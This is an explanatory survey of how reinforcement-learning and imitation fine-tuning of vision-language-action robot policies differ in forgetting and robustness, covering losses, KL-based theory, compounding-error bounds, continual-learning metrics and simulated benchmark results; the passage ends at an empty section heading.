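# Forgetting and Robustness in Robot Policies Fine-Tuned by Reinforcement Learning or by Imitation

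## Robot policies, two ways to fine-tune them, and how forgetting is measured

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. A visuomotor policy does this from camera images. Much of the research on visuomotor policies has used small networks trained from scratch on a few tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a newer and much larger kind of visuomotor policy. Its developers start with a vision-language model, a network that has learned to link pictures and text from large amounts of both on the internet. They then train it on recorded robot demonstrations to output robot actions instead of words, hoping that its general knowledge about objects and language carries over to the robot.

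A pretrained VLA is often not reliable enough for a particular robot and task, so users fine-tune it by training it further on that task. Imitation fine-tuning, also called behavior cloning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the policy to reproduce demonstrated actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning has the policy attempt the task, scores the attempts with a reward, and makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than expected. Either method changes weights that earlier skills depend on, so the policy may get worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe, and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. The two methods may differ in how much forgetting they cause and in how well the resulting policy handles objects, scenes and instructions it wasn't trained on.

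### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Many fine-tuning experiments start from OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The model takes one camera image and a written instruction. A vision encoder converts patches of the image into lists of numbers, a small projector network maps these into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model (Llama 2) processes the image and instruction as one sequence. It then outputs seven tokens, the units in which a language model normally produces text. Each token stands for one number in the robot's next movement. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025), which describes a later model with the same backbone, lists three numbers for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

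Kim and colleagues converted continuous movements into tokens by dividing each of the seven action dimensions into 256 bins of equal width, which span the 1st to 99th percentile of the training actions. For example, suppose the range for sideways movement is −20 to +20 millimeters. Each bin is then about 0.16 millimeters wide, and a movement of +6 millimeters falls into bin 166, counting from zero. They used percentiles instead of the extreme values because a few outliers would stretch the range and make every bin wider. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 spare tokens, so they overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary. After the robot carries out a movement, the camera supplies a new image and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

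The model assigns a probability to each of the action's seven tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole action, which RL fine-tuning requires.

Other VLAs have a different action head, the last part of the network, which outputs the movement. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, covers several. One is an L1 regression head, which outputs the numbers directly and trains on the absolute error. The overview's example is OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that predicts a short chunk of movements at once. In *Simple Recipe Works*, however, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) treat OpenVLA-OFT as a token model when they apply RL to it, presumably because a plain regression head outputs a movement without a probability.

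Diffusion and flow-matching heads also produce continuous numbers, but over several steps. A diffusion head starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until an action remains. A flow-matching head, such as the one in the VLA Pi-0, learns a velocity field $v_\theta$ and moves a random starting point $x$ according to $dx/dt = v_\theta(x,t)$ until it reaches an action. These heads can represent several good actions at once, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a regression head tends towards a compromise between them. They are awkward to train with RL because the starting point determines the whole path, which leaves no random choices along the way whose probabilities the algorithm can adjust. Hu and colleagues adopt an existing remedy, Flow-SDE, which adds a controlled amount of Gaussian noise at each step.

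### The two losses

Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ after image $o_t$ and instruction $l$. For a policy that outputs tokens, the imitation loss over a set $D$ of demonstrations is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l).$$

The loss falls when the policy puts more probability on what the demonstrator did. It contains no term for whether the robot succeeds, and every recorded action counts equally, useful or not. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, met a practical consequence. Their demonstrations came from a motion planner and included idle steps, and policies that trained on them often got stuck in the middle of a task. Deleting about a third of the actions largely cured it. (For heads that do not output tokens, the logarithm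 gives way to an L1 or denoising error, but the principle is the same.)

The policy-gradient loss, the usual form of RL fine-tuning, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)\Big].$$

The log-probability is the same as before, but the actions now come from rollouts $\tau$, which are complete attempts at the task by the current policy, and each action is weighted by its advantage $A_t$. The advantage is positive if the action turned out better than expected and negative if it turned out worse, so training makes better-than-expected actions more likely. Replacing the rollouts with demonstrations and setting every advantage to 1 gives the imitation loss. Explanations of why the two methods change a policy differently usually start with the reliance on the policy's own rollouts (on-policy data).

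Rewards in this field tend to be sparse. Hu and colleagues give 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Liu, Gao and colleagues give 1.0 for placing the correct object and another 0.1 for grasping and holding it. A policy that never succeeds would have little to learn from, so both teams began with a short round of imitation fine-tuning. Liu, Gao and colleagues used 140 demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues used between 10 and 432, depending on the benchmark. The base policy in an RL experiment, meaning the policy just before the fine-tuning under study, has therefore often had some imitation fine-tuning already.

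### Better than expected: PPO and GRPO

RL algorithms differ mainly in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, a second network that predicts from the current state $s$ how much reward is still to come, $V(s)$. If the critic's prediction is 0.4 before a movement and 0.7 after it, and no reward arrives in between, the movement was worth about +0.3. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that normally accompanies PPO, adds up such one-step surprises over the rest of the rollout:

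$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big[r_{t+k} + \gamma V(s_{t+k+1}) - V(s_{t+k})\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how fast the weight of later surprises shrinks. A separate critic the size of a VLA takes a lot of compute, so Liu, Gao and colleagues instead used a three-layer network attached to the VLA's backbone as the critic.

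Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a critic. The policy attempts the task several times, and the group's average return serves as the expected return. The advantage is $\hat A = (R - \mu_R)/\sigma_R$, where $R$ is the return of one rollout and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Hu and colleagues use groups of eight. If two of the eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so every action in a successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every action in a failed one about −0.58. This form of GRPO therefore cannot distinguish good movements from bad ones within a rollout. A group in which all rollouts succeed or all fail provides no training signal, because every return equals the mean. Hu and colleagues chose training tasks that the base policy solved sometimes but not nearly always, which makes such groups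 less common.

Studies use the name GRPO for more than one calculation, so a result for GRPO in one study may not apply to another. In Liu, Gao and colleagues' version, the advantage at a given step is a sum of normalized rewards from later steps.

Both algorithms also limit how much one update can change the policy. They compute the ratio $\rho$ of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability during the rollout, and they maximize the smaller of $\rho \hat A$ and the same product with $\rho$ clipped to a narrow range. Hu and colleagues use a range of 0.80 to 1.28, so once a good action has become 1.28 times as likely as before, making it more likely does not increase the objective any further in that update.

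### Low-rank adaptation

Updating all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, so most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for language models. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ of the pretrained network, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes it and learns a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 32, full fine-tuning would adjust 16.8 million numbers and LoRA adjusts 262,144, or one sixty-fourth as many. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the model as before.

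LoRA works with either loss. Liu, Gao and colleagues use it at rank 32 for both imitation and RL. If they had used it only for RL, their comparison would have mixed the effect of the training signal with the effect of restricting the weights.

### The simulated benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, where thousands of rollouts are affordable and a program can check success.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the standard benchmark for learning tasks in sequence. It has 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing: where the target bowl sits (LIBERO-Spatial), which object to move (LIBERO-Object) or what to do with a fixed set of objects (LIBERO-Goal). The remaining 100 tasks mix these variations, and ten of the long ones form a suite called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10.

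ManiSkill is a simulator and set of manipulation tasks built on the SAPIEN physics engine. Liu, Gao and colleagues used it to create a pick-and-place task with many controlled variations.

RoboCasa simulates everyday household tasks in varied scenes, and many of the tasks are not pick-and-place. Those that Hu and colleagues selected include turning on a faucet and pressing the button of a coffee machine.

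### Three questions that papers often merge

"Generalization" and "forgetting" can each refer to several things, and a policy may do well on one and badly on another.

One question is whether the policy keeps its earlier skills. For example, if it learns to put the milk in the basket and then learns to put the butter in, can it still put the milk in?

A separate question is how well the policy does on tasks it wasn't fine-tuned on. A VLA can often do some of these after pretraining alone, and fine-tuning may erode or improve that ability. Hu and colleagues test this by training on five of the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite and holding out the other five. Their base policy already succeeded in about half of its attempts at the held-out LIBERO-Spatial tasks, so held-out scores after fine-tuning need to be compared with the base policy's score.

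Another measure is success at a trained task under changed conditions. Conditions are in-distribution if they come from the same range as in training, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Liu, Gao and colleagues sort the changes into three kinds. Vision changes include unseen tables and textures laid over the image. Semantic changes include unseen objects, unseen containers and new wordings of the instruction. Execution changes include new positions for the object or the robot arm, and a test in which the object is moved to another place on the table mid-attempt.

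Whether a test counts as a new task or a changed condition is partly a matter of convention. If a policy trained only on other groceries is instructed to put ketchup in a basket, Hu and colleagues call this a held-out task, while Liu, Gao and colleagues would call it a familiar task with an unseen object. Such tests also involve language grounding, the policy's ability to act on the instruction and not only on the scene. A scene with a single object on the table hardly tests this, because the policy can pick up that object regardless of the instruction.

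### Measuring retention: a worked example

To measure retention, researchers train a policy on tasks one after another and test it on all of them after each stage. The results form a matrix in which $S_{i,j}$ is the success rate on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 through $i$, and $S_{0,j}$ is the base policy's rate. Here is an invented example showing success rates, in percent, on three tasks and the average over a set of held-out tasks.

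| Stage | Task A | Task B | Task C | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| After A | 90 | 50 | 35 | 47 |
| After B | 70 | 80 | 40 | 44 |
| After C | 60 | 70 | 90 | 40 |

The last row gives the final policy's average success, which is the mean over the trained tasks, and its held-out success, which is the mean over tasks outside the training sequence. The change in held-out success from the base policy shows whether the policy kept its pretrained abilities.

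Forgetting is usually measured by negative backward transfer (NBT), the average fall in success on earlier tasks after the policy has learned later ones. Zero means no net forgetting, and a negative value means later training improved success on the earlier tasks. Hu and colleagues measure only the fall between the end of a task's training and the end of all training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues average the fall over every later stage, as do Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*.

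There is even less agreement on how to define forward transfer. Hu and colleagues define it as how much training on earlier tasks improves success on a new task before training on that task starts. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) defines it as success on a task right after training on it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues average success over checkpoints during that training, so their figure also reflects how fast the policy learns. They combine this average with success at later stages in a summary score, the area under the success curve (AUC). The matrix has no such checkpoints, so the AUC below uses success right after training instead of the checkpoint average.

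| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | (60 + 70 + 90) / 3 | 73.3 |
| Held-out success, change from base | 40 − 45 | −5 |
| NBT, end of training only | [(90 − 60) + (80 − 70)] / 2 | 20 |
| NBT, all later stages | task A: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25; task B: 10; mean of the two | 17.5 |
| Forward transfer, gain before own training | [(50 − 40) + (40 − 30)] / 2 | 10 |
| Forward transfer, success after own training | (90 + 80 + 90) / 3 | 86.7 |
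| AUC | task A: 73.3; task B: 75; task C: 90; mean of the three | 79.4 |

The same policy thus has a forward transfer of 10 or of 86.7. The gap between the two versions of NBT is smaller. As printed, the formula of Liu, Zhu and colleagues includes the last task, which has no later stages, so its term is zero divided by zero. *Memory Anchors* avoids this by leaving the last task out, which gives 17.5. Counting the last task as zero and dividing by three would give 11.7. *RIFAR* (2026), a paper on continual learning for robots, uses NBT to mean "normalized backward transfer". Comparing NBT between papers is only safe after checking the formula.

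NBT has limits under any formula. It doesn't show whether a policy is still better at a task than it was before fine-tuning. Success on task A fell 30 points from its peak, three-quarters of what it had gained, but ended at 60 percent, above the base policy's 50. NBT also leaves out every skill that was not in the training sequence, so held-out success should be reported with it. And a policy that learns little can have a low NBT because it has little to forget. If success on a task falls from 10 to 5 percent, NBT is 5; if it falls from 95 to 85, NBT is 10, though most people would prefer the second policy. Liu, Kim and colleagues warn about this last problem and report average success alongside NBT.

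For changed conditions, Liu, Gao and colleagues use the relative OOD drop,

$$P = \frac{\text{OOD} - \text{IND}}{\text{IND}},$$

where IND is in-distribution success and OOD is success under the change. A policy that goes from 80 to 60 percent has a drop of −25 percent. One that goes from 40 to 32 has a drop of only −20 percent and is still the worse policy in both conditions, so the ratio needs the raw success rates beside it.

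## Why the two methods should change a policy differently

In RL fine-tuning, the policy produces its own training data. Because the policy picks the actions, training should change its behavior less than imitation would, so it should forget less. Its mistakes also affect which states it trains on, so it should get better at recovering from them. These two arguments are independent, and both have weak points.

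### How each gradient treats an unlikely action

Take a policy that faces a single situation and chooses among a few actions. It gives each action $k$ a score $z_k$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Imitation reduces $-\log \pi_{a^*}$, where $a^*$ is the demonstrated action. One step of gradient descent changes each score in proportion to

$$\mathbb{1}[k = a^*] - \pi_k.$$

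For the demonstrated action this is $1 - \pi_{a^*}$, so the push is strongest when the policy found the action unlikely. RL instead raises the expected reward $J = \sum_k \pi_k r_k$, and the policy gradient for each score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k (r_k - J) = \pi_k A_k.$$

Here the advantage $A_k$ is the action's reward minus the average reward. The factor $\pi_k$ appears because the policy has to sample an action before it can learn from it. Hu and colleagues make the same comparison for VLAs, noting that imitation raises the log-probability of a demonstrated action however unlikely the action was, while a policy gradient only reweights actions the policy already takes.

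As an example, suppose a base policy chooses among three grasps, and only the last two succeed. The demonstrator uses the third.

| | Grasp 1 | Grasp 2 | Grasp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First change in score, imitation | −0.60 | −0.39 | +0.99 |
| First change in score, policy gradient | −0.24 | +0.234 | +0.006 |
| Policy that fully imitates grasp 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
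| Policy that keeps the base proportions among successful grasps | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Imitation pushes grasp 3 up 165 times as hard as the policy gradient does, and it pushes grasp 2 down even though grasp 2 works. Both policies in the last two rows always succeed. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln (p_k / q_k)$, measured in nats, shows how far each has moved from the base policy. For the imitation policy, KL(new, base) is ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, or 4.6 nats. In the other policy, each successful grasp has become 2.5 times as likely, so KL(new, base) is ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats.

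Imitation doesn't have to move a policy this far. If the demonstrator had used grasp 2, full imitation would have moved the policy by ln(1/0.39), or 0.94 nats, which is almost the best possible value. But the imitation loss does not favor demonstrators whose habits resemble the policy's.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that 0.92 is the minimum. Sampling from the base policy and discarding the failures gives the policy closest to the base, in KL(new, base), among all those that always succeed. Its distance from the base is $-\ln p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the base policy's success rate. They then describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly taking the successful part of the current policy's behavior and fitting the policy to it. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The name "RL's Razor" refers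 to this preference for nearby solutions.

The proof holds under fairly strict conditions. It covers a single decision with a reward of 0 or 1, and the fit in each round must be exact or have errors with a finite total. It also requires a well-behaved family of policies, and Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks generally don't form one. Plain gradient steps already deviate a little in the grasp example, because grasp 2 gets 39 times the push of grasp 3. Its share among the successful grasps therefore keeps growing, though this can raise the KL only from 0.92 to 0.94. For a robot, the single decision would have to stand for a whole rollout, which also depends on chance events in the physics that a policy can't reweight.

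The formula also shows that the required change depends heavily on the base policy. A policy that succeeds half the time can become perfect by moving 0.69 nats, but one that succeeds 1 percent of the time has to move at least 4.6 nats, whichever method trains it.

### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Staying close to the base policy on the new task is useful here only if it protects the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that it does, and that the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned policies on inputs from the new task predicts how much the model forgets, regardless of the training method.

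Their most controlled evidence comes from a toy problem, ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. Many different policies are therefore perfect, as with the grasps. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. For imitation they chose arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. For RL they rewarded any answer of the right parity. Across about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, forgetting plotted against KL followed a single curve for both methods. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, accounting for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure),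 as did changes in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55). In their language-model experiments, the fit with KL was looser, at 0.71. They also ran one robot experiment.

They then tested the effect of KL separately from the choice of algorithm. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original model and trained a network by imitation on labels drawn from that policy. This network forgot less than the RL-trained ones. Imitation can retain old skills very well if the labels are close to what the model would already have done, but this is hard to arrange when the demonstrations come from a human or a motion planner.

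KL is not symmetric, and papers differ in which direction they call "forward". The predictor in *RL's Razor* is KL(base, new), which averages over the base policy's actions and so penalizes making those actions less likely. The theorem in the same paper uses KL(new, base), which penalizes taking actions that were unlikely under the base policy. Hu and colleagues use KL(new, base), call it forward, and cite the correlation from *RL's Razor* in support, although that correlation is for KL(base, new).

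In the grasp example, KL(base, new) is infinite for both fine-tuned policies, because both have dropped a grasp that the base policy used 60 percent of the time. Real policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the imitator keeps a probability of 0.01 for grasps 1 and 2 together, split in their old proportions, and the other policy keeps 0.01 for grasp 1. Then KL(base, new) is 4.5 nats for the imitator and 2.1 for the other policy, so the imitator still has the larger divergence.

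The mix-up probably does little harm to the argument, because KL(new, base) predicted forgetting almost as well on ParityMNIST ($R^2$ = 0.93) and both directions pick out the same closest policy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on on-policy self-distillation, splits KL(base, new) into two parts. The first depends only on the two policies' success rates. The second is zero if the new policy keeps the base policy's proportions among successes and among failures. The paper's link between KL and forgetting is an explicit assumption, and it covers only policies with equal success on the new task.

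### Small changes on the new task, large changes on the old ones

A policy forgets when its behavior changes on old tasks, and *RL's Razor* measures KL on new ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that uses old-task inputs instead. If the reward on an old task can vary by at most $B$, and an attempt has $H$ steps, then

$$|\text{change in expected reward on the old task}| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\, \bar D_{\text{old}}},$$

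where $\bar D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL(old, new) per step over situations that the old policy meets on the old task. They derived it for vision-language models that write text, so their steps are tokens. The same derivation works for robot rollouts, because the physics is identical under both policies and cancels out. Take a task with 100 movements, a reward of 1 for success, and an average KL of only 0.001 nats per movement. The bound then allows success to fall by as much as 22 percentage points, so even the right KL gives a loose guarantee on long tasks. KL on the new task can stand in for it, Luo and colleagues argue, only when the new and old inputs are sufficiently similar.

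A linear model shows how the two can come apart. Let an action's score be $w \cdot x$, where $x$ describes the input and $w$ holds the weights. A gradient step on a new-task input $x$ that raises the score there by 0.1 changes the score on an old-task input $x'$ by

$$0.1 \times \frac{x \cdot x'}{x \cdot x}.$$

With $x = (1, 0)$, the score on an old input (0, 1) doesn't change. On an old input (3, 1) it changes by 0.3, three times as much as on the input used for training. KL on the new task is the same in both cases. The correlation in *RL's Razor* may therefore depend on how the old and new tasks overlap inside the models that Shenfeld and colleagues tested. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why larger KL on the new task damages old skills.

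In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation using a simulation with bell curves. The ideal policy has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, and the policy in training starts on or near the old peak. Imitation trains on data from the new peak, while RL trains on data from the policy itself. They measured the policy's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained until overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

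When the policy was a single bell curve, RL forgot slightly more than imitation, with overlap with the old peak falling by 0.70 compared with 0.64. A single curve can't cover both peaks well, so it has to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. When the policy had two bell curves, RL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the other largely intact, whereas imitation lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Even with two curves, RL began to forget when the spare curve started far from the new peak. This fits the formula above, in which a base policy that is bad at the new task has to change a lot.

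*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion analytically for the case where the old and new behaviors are two well-separated peaks in a probability distribution. Imitation on new data can take all the probability away from the old peak, while the RL objective changes that peak only by an exponentially small amount. However, this RL objective has a target that explicitly includes the old behavior, unlike a plain reward for success on the new task.

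Experiments on language models give the KL account mixed support. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(base, new) and forgetting, and imitation of the initial model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting. Although those answers are samples from the closest successful policy, the models trained on them ended up much further from the initial model than the RL-trained ones did. Training on samples from a policy close to the initial model therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays close to it. For robots, Hu and colleagues found that on-policy RL was not enough by itself to keep forgetting low, and that low-rank adaptation and a large pretrained model mattered too.

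### Errors that compound

The second argument concerns what happens after a mistake. Demonstrations contain only the states that a competent demonstrator reaches. If the demonstrator always lowers the gripper directly over a can, the data have no example of a gripper two centimeters to the left of the can. If a policy trained by imitation drifts there, it has to extrapolate, and a bad action takes it further from the states in the data.

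In 2010, Ross and Bagnell bounded how much reward an imitator loses relative to the demonstrator. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates their result: if the imitator picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each state, and the task lasts $H$ steps, the loss is at most of the order of $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$. Informally, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if the imitator never recovers, it loses the reward from the remaining $H - t + 1$ steps. Summing the expected loss over all $t$ gives roughly $\varepsilon H^2 / 2$.

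An imitator that makes one mistake per thousand steps loses an average of 4.9 steps of a 100-step task and 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. If it could recover from every mistake within one step, it would lose an average of only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

The quadratic growth depends on a reward at every step. Most of the robot experiments here reward success once, at the end, so the relevant quantity is the chance of making any mistake. In the same example, this chance is 9.5 percent for 100 steps and 18 percent for 200, so it grows almost linearly.

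Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even this can be too pessimistic. The older analysis fixes the error rate per step and asks how the damage grows with the horizon. They instead fix the number of demonstrations, $n$, and analyze the log loss, which is also what token-based VLAs use. They compare whole trajectories. Until the imitator first disagrees with a deterministic demonstrator, the two behave identically, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. This removes the step at which errors get amplified. For a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and total reward between 0 and $R$, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

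$$8R \cdot \frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $H$ doesn't appear in the bound. If reward is given only for success, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations, provided the policy class doesn't become more complex. If reward is given at every step, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the loss didn't grow with the horizon once they normalized the reward.

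The result requires that the demonstrator is deterministic, that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, and that the policy shares parameters across time steps. VLAs meet the last condition. Human demonstrators may not meet the first two, since they vary from one attempt to the next and may react to things that the robot's camera doesn't show. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator is stochastic and there is reward at every step, the number of demonstrations must still grow with the square of the horizon in the worst case.

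Continuous actions also make imitation harder, because an imitator can't be expected to match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the system is stable and the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a controller that copies them faithfully will destabilize one. In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and predicting chunks of several actions helped further, but every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands at all.

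How closely the theorem applies to a policy depends on its action head. An L1 regression head comes closest to the imitators in the theorem, although the action chunks of OpenVLA-OFT should help. The strongest form of the result doesn't apply to a head that picks from 256 bins, because it isn't smooth, or to a diffusion head, because its randomness depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behavior cloning can work if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

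RL deals with the problem by training the policy in the states its mistakes lead to, such as the one with the gripper two centimeters to the left. The policy can learn to recover if some of the movements it samples there end in a successful grasp. Liu, Gao and colleagues cite compounding errors as a reason to expect better generalization from RL.

The benefit comes from training on the states the learner itself reaches, and doesn't require a reward. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and an expert gives the correct action for each state it reached. This can reduce the growth in mistakes to nearly linear in the horizon, but an expert has to be available throughout training.

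A policy's mistakes won't introduce a new tablecloth or an unfamiliar object, so compounding errors give little reason to expect RL to help with either. If compounding errors are the main reason the two methods differ in robustness, RL should help most with disturbed positions and less with changes in appearance.

### Actions the policy never tries

The factor $\pi_k$ that protects old behavior also makes rare actions slow to learn. If only grasp 3 worked, the base policy would try it at least once in a group of eight rollouts with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7 percent. Every other group would contain only failures and give GRPO no signal. At a base probability of 0.0001, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain a success, and at zero GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. A single demonstration would immediately give grasp 3 a push of 0.99 or more. Long tasks can make success even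 rarer. If a task takes ten unusual choices, each with probability 0.1, the policy succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts.

The same limit applies to recovery. A policy that reaches the state with the misplaced gripper learns nothing useful there if it never samples a movement back towards the can.

A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice RL depends on successes being frequent enough for the available number of rollouts. They were frequent enough in Liu, Gao and colleagues' pick-and-place task. The original OpenVLA model performed poorly there, and a warm-up on demonstrations roughly halved the simulation steps RL needed. But RL without the warm-up eventually reached comparable returns, so the base policy must already have been sampling some useful actions.

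## Simulated tests with new scenes and disturbed starts

If compounding errors explain the difference in robustness, RL should help more with disturbed positions than with new scenery. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested the same policies on both kinds of change, and their results fit this prediction well. Results from other policies and benchmarks are more mixed.

### The experiment

A simulated WidowX-250S arm in ManiSkill has to pick up an object and put it on a yellow plate, following an instruction such as "put banana on plate". In each training episode, the simulator selects one of 16 objects and one of 16 table appearances, then places the object and the plate at random within a rectangle on the table. The arm always starts in the same pose.

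Liu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on this task with each method, using rank-32 LoRA for both. They chose PPO for RL. It learned the task better than GRPO or direct preference optimization (which learns from pairs of better and worse attempts). PPO training started from the OpenVLA model they had warmed up on 140 demonstrations and took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics card. The download page for the resulting model, gen-robot's *VLA-RL-Study*, lists about 1.5 million simulation steps of training.

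The imitation data came from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Liu and colleagues trained imitation policies on sets ranging from a few hundred to 64,000 trajectories. Success stopped improving at about 16,000, both in-distribution and on unseen objects and tables, so they used the 16,000-trajectory policy for the comparison. RL is unlikely to have won simply by seeing more data, because the 64,000 trajectories contain about 1.26 million movements, nearly as many as the RL policy made in training, and they worked no better than 16,000.

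On a test with unseen objects and tables, RL overtook this imitation policy after about 0.4 million steps and finished 42.6 percent ahead. Because that figure combines two changes, it is a poor measure of RL's advantage in new scenes. On unseen tables alone, RL finished 17 percent ahead, and its advantage on unseen objects was much larger.

### Success under each change

The vision tests either use five unseen tables or blend a texture into the camera image. The texture covers either the object, plate and arm ("texture") or the whole image ("noise"), and its crop and size change at every step. Its weight in the blend is 0.3 in the weak tests and 0.5 in the strong ones.

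In the execution tests, the object and plate lie outside the training rectangle, the arm's joints start at random angles, or the object jumps to a new place on the table at the fifth step.

The table shows average success, in percent, over three random seeds. The last two columns show each score divided by the same policy's in-distribution score. This ratio equals one plus the relative OOD drop.

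| Test | Imitation | RL | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 78.1 | 93.8 | | |
| Unseen tables | 71.9 | 84.4 | 92 | 90 |
| Weak texture | 71.9 | 83.3 | 92 | 89 |
| Strong texture | 55.7 | 63.0 | 71 | 67 |
| Weak noise | 70.8 | 85.4 | 91 | 91 |
| Strong noise | 50.5 | 66.7 | 65 | 71 |
| Unseen object and plate positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 73 | 86 |
| Unseen robot pose | 33.9 | 79.7 | 43 | 85 |
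| Object moved mid-episode | 28.6 | 74.5 | 37 | 79 |

RL has the higher success rate in every row, but on the five vision tests each policy keeps an average of 82 percent of its in-distribution success rate. RL therefore does better on unfamiliar tables mainly because its in-distribution success rate is higher. Liu and colleagues suspect that neither method adds visual robustness beyond what the 16 training tables provide. The small differences in individual rows mean little, since the standard deviation across seeds on unseen tables was 5.1 points for imitation and 3.4 for RL.

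In the execution tests, by contrast, imitation keeps an average of 51 percent of its success rate and RL keeps 84 percent. RL also does better when the loss is measured in percentage points. With an unseen robot pose, imitation loses 44 points and RL loses 14.

That result depends on counting successes rather than failures. The unseen pose raises imitation's failure rate from 21.9 to 66.1 percent and RL's from 6.2 to 20.3 percent, so both roughly triple. When two policies start from such different scores, no single formula can measure how robust each one is. It would be better to compare policies with similar in-distribution scores, which a later re-run of the experiment makes possible.

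Liu and colleagues also recorded how often each policy grasped the correct object. Under the strong texture, imitation grasped it slightly more often than RL (83.9 percent compared with 80.2) but placed it on the plate less often. When the robot started in an unseen pose, imitation grasped the object in only 64.6 percent of attempts, compared with 91.7 for RL. After grasping it, imitation finished the task about half the time, and RL finished it 87 percent of the time. The changes in scenery left the two about equally good at grasping, while the unseen starting pose made imitation worse at both grasping the object and placing it.

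### Recovery and the states seen in training

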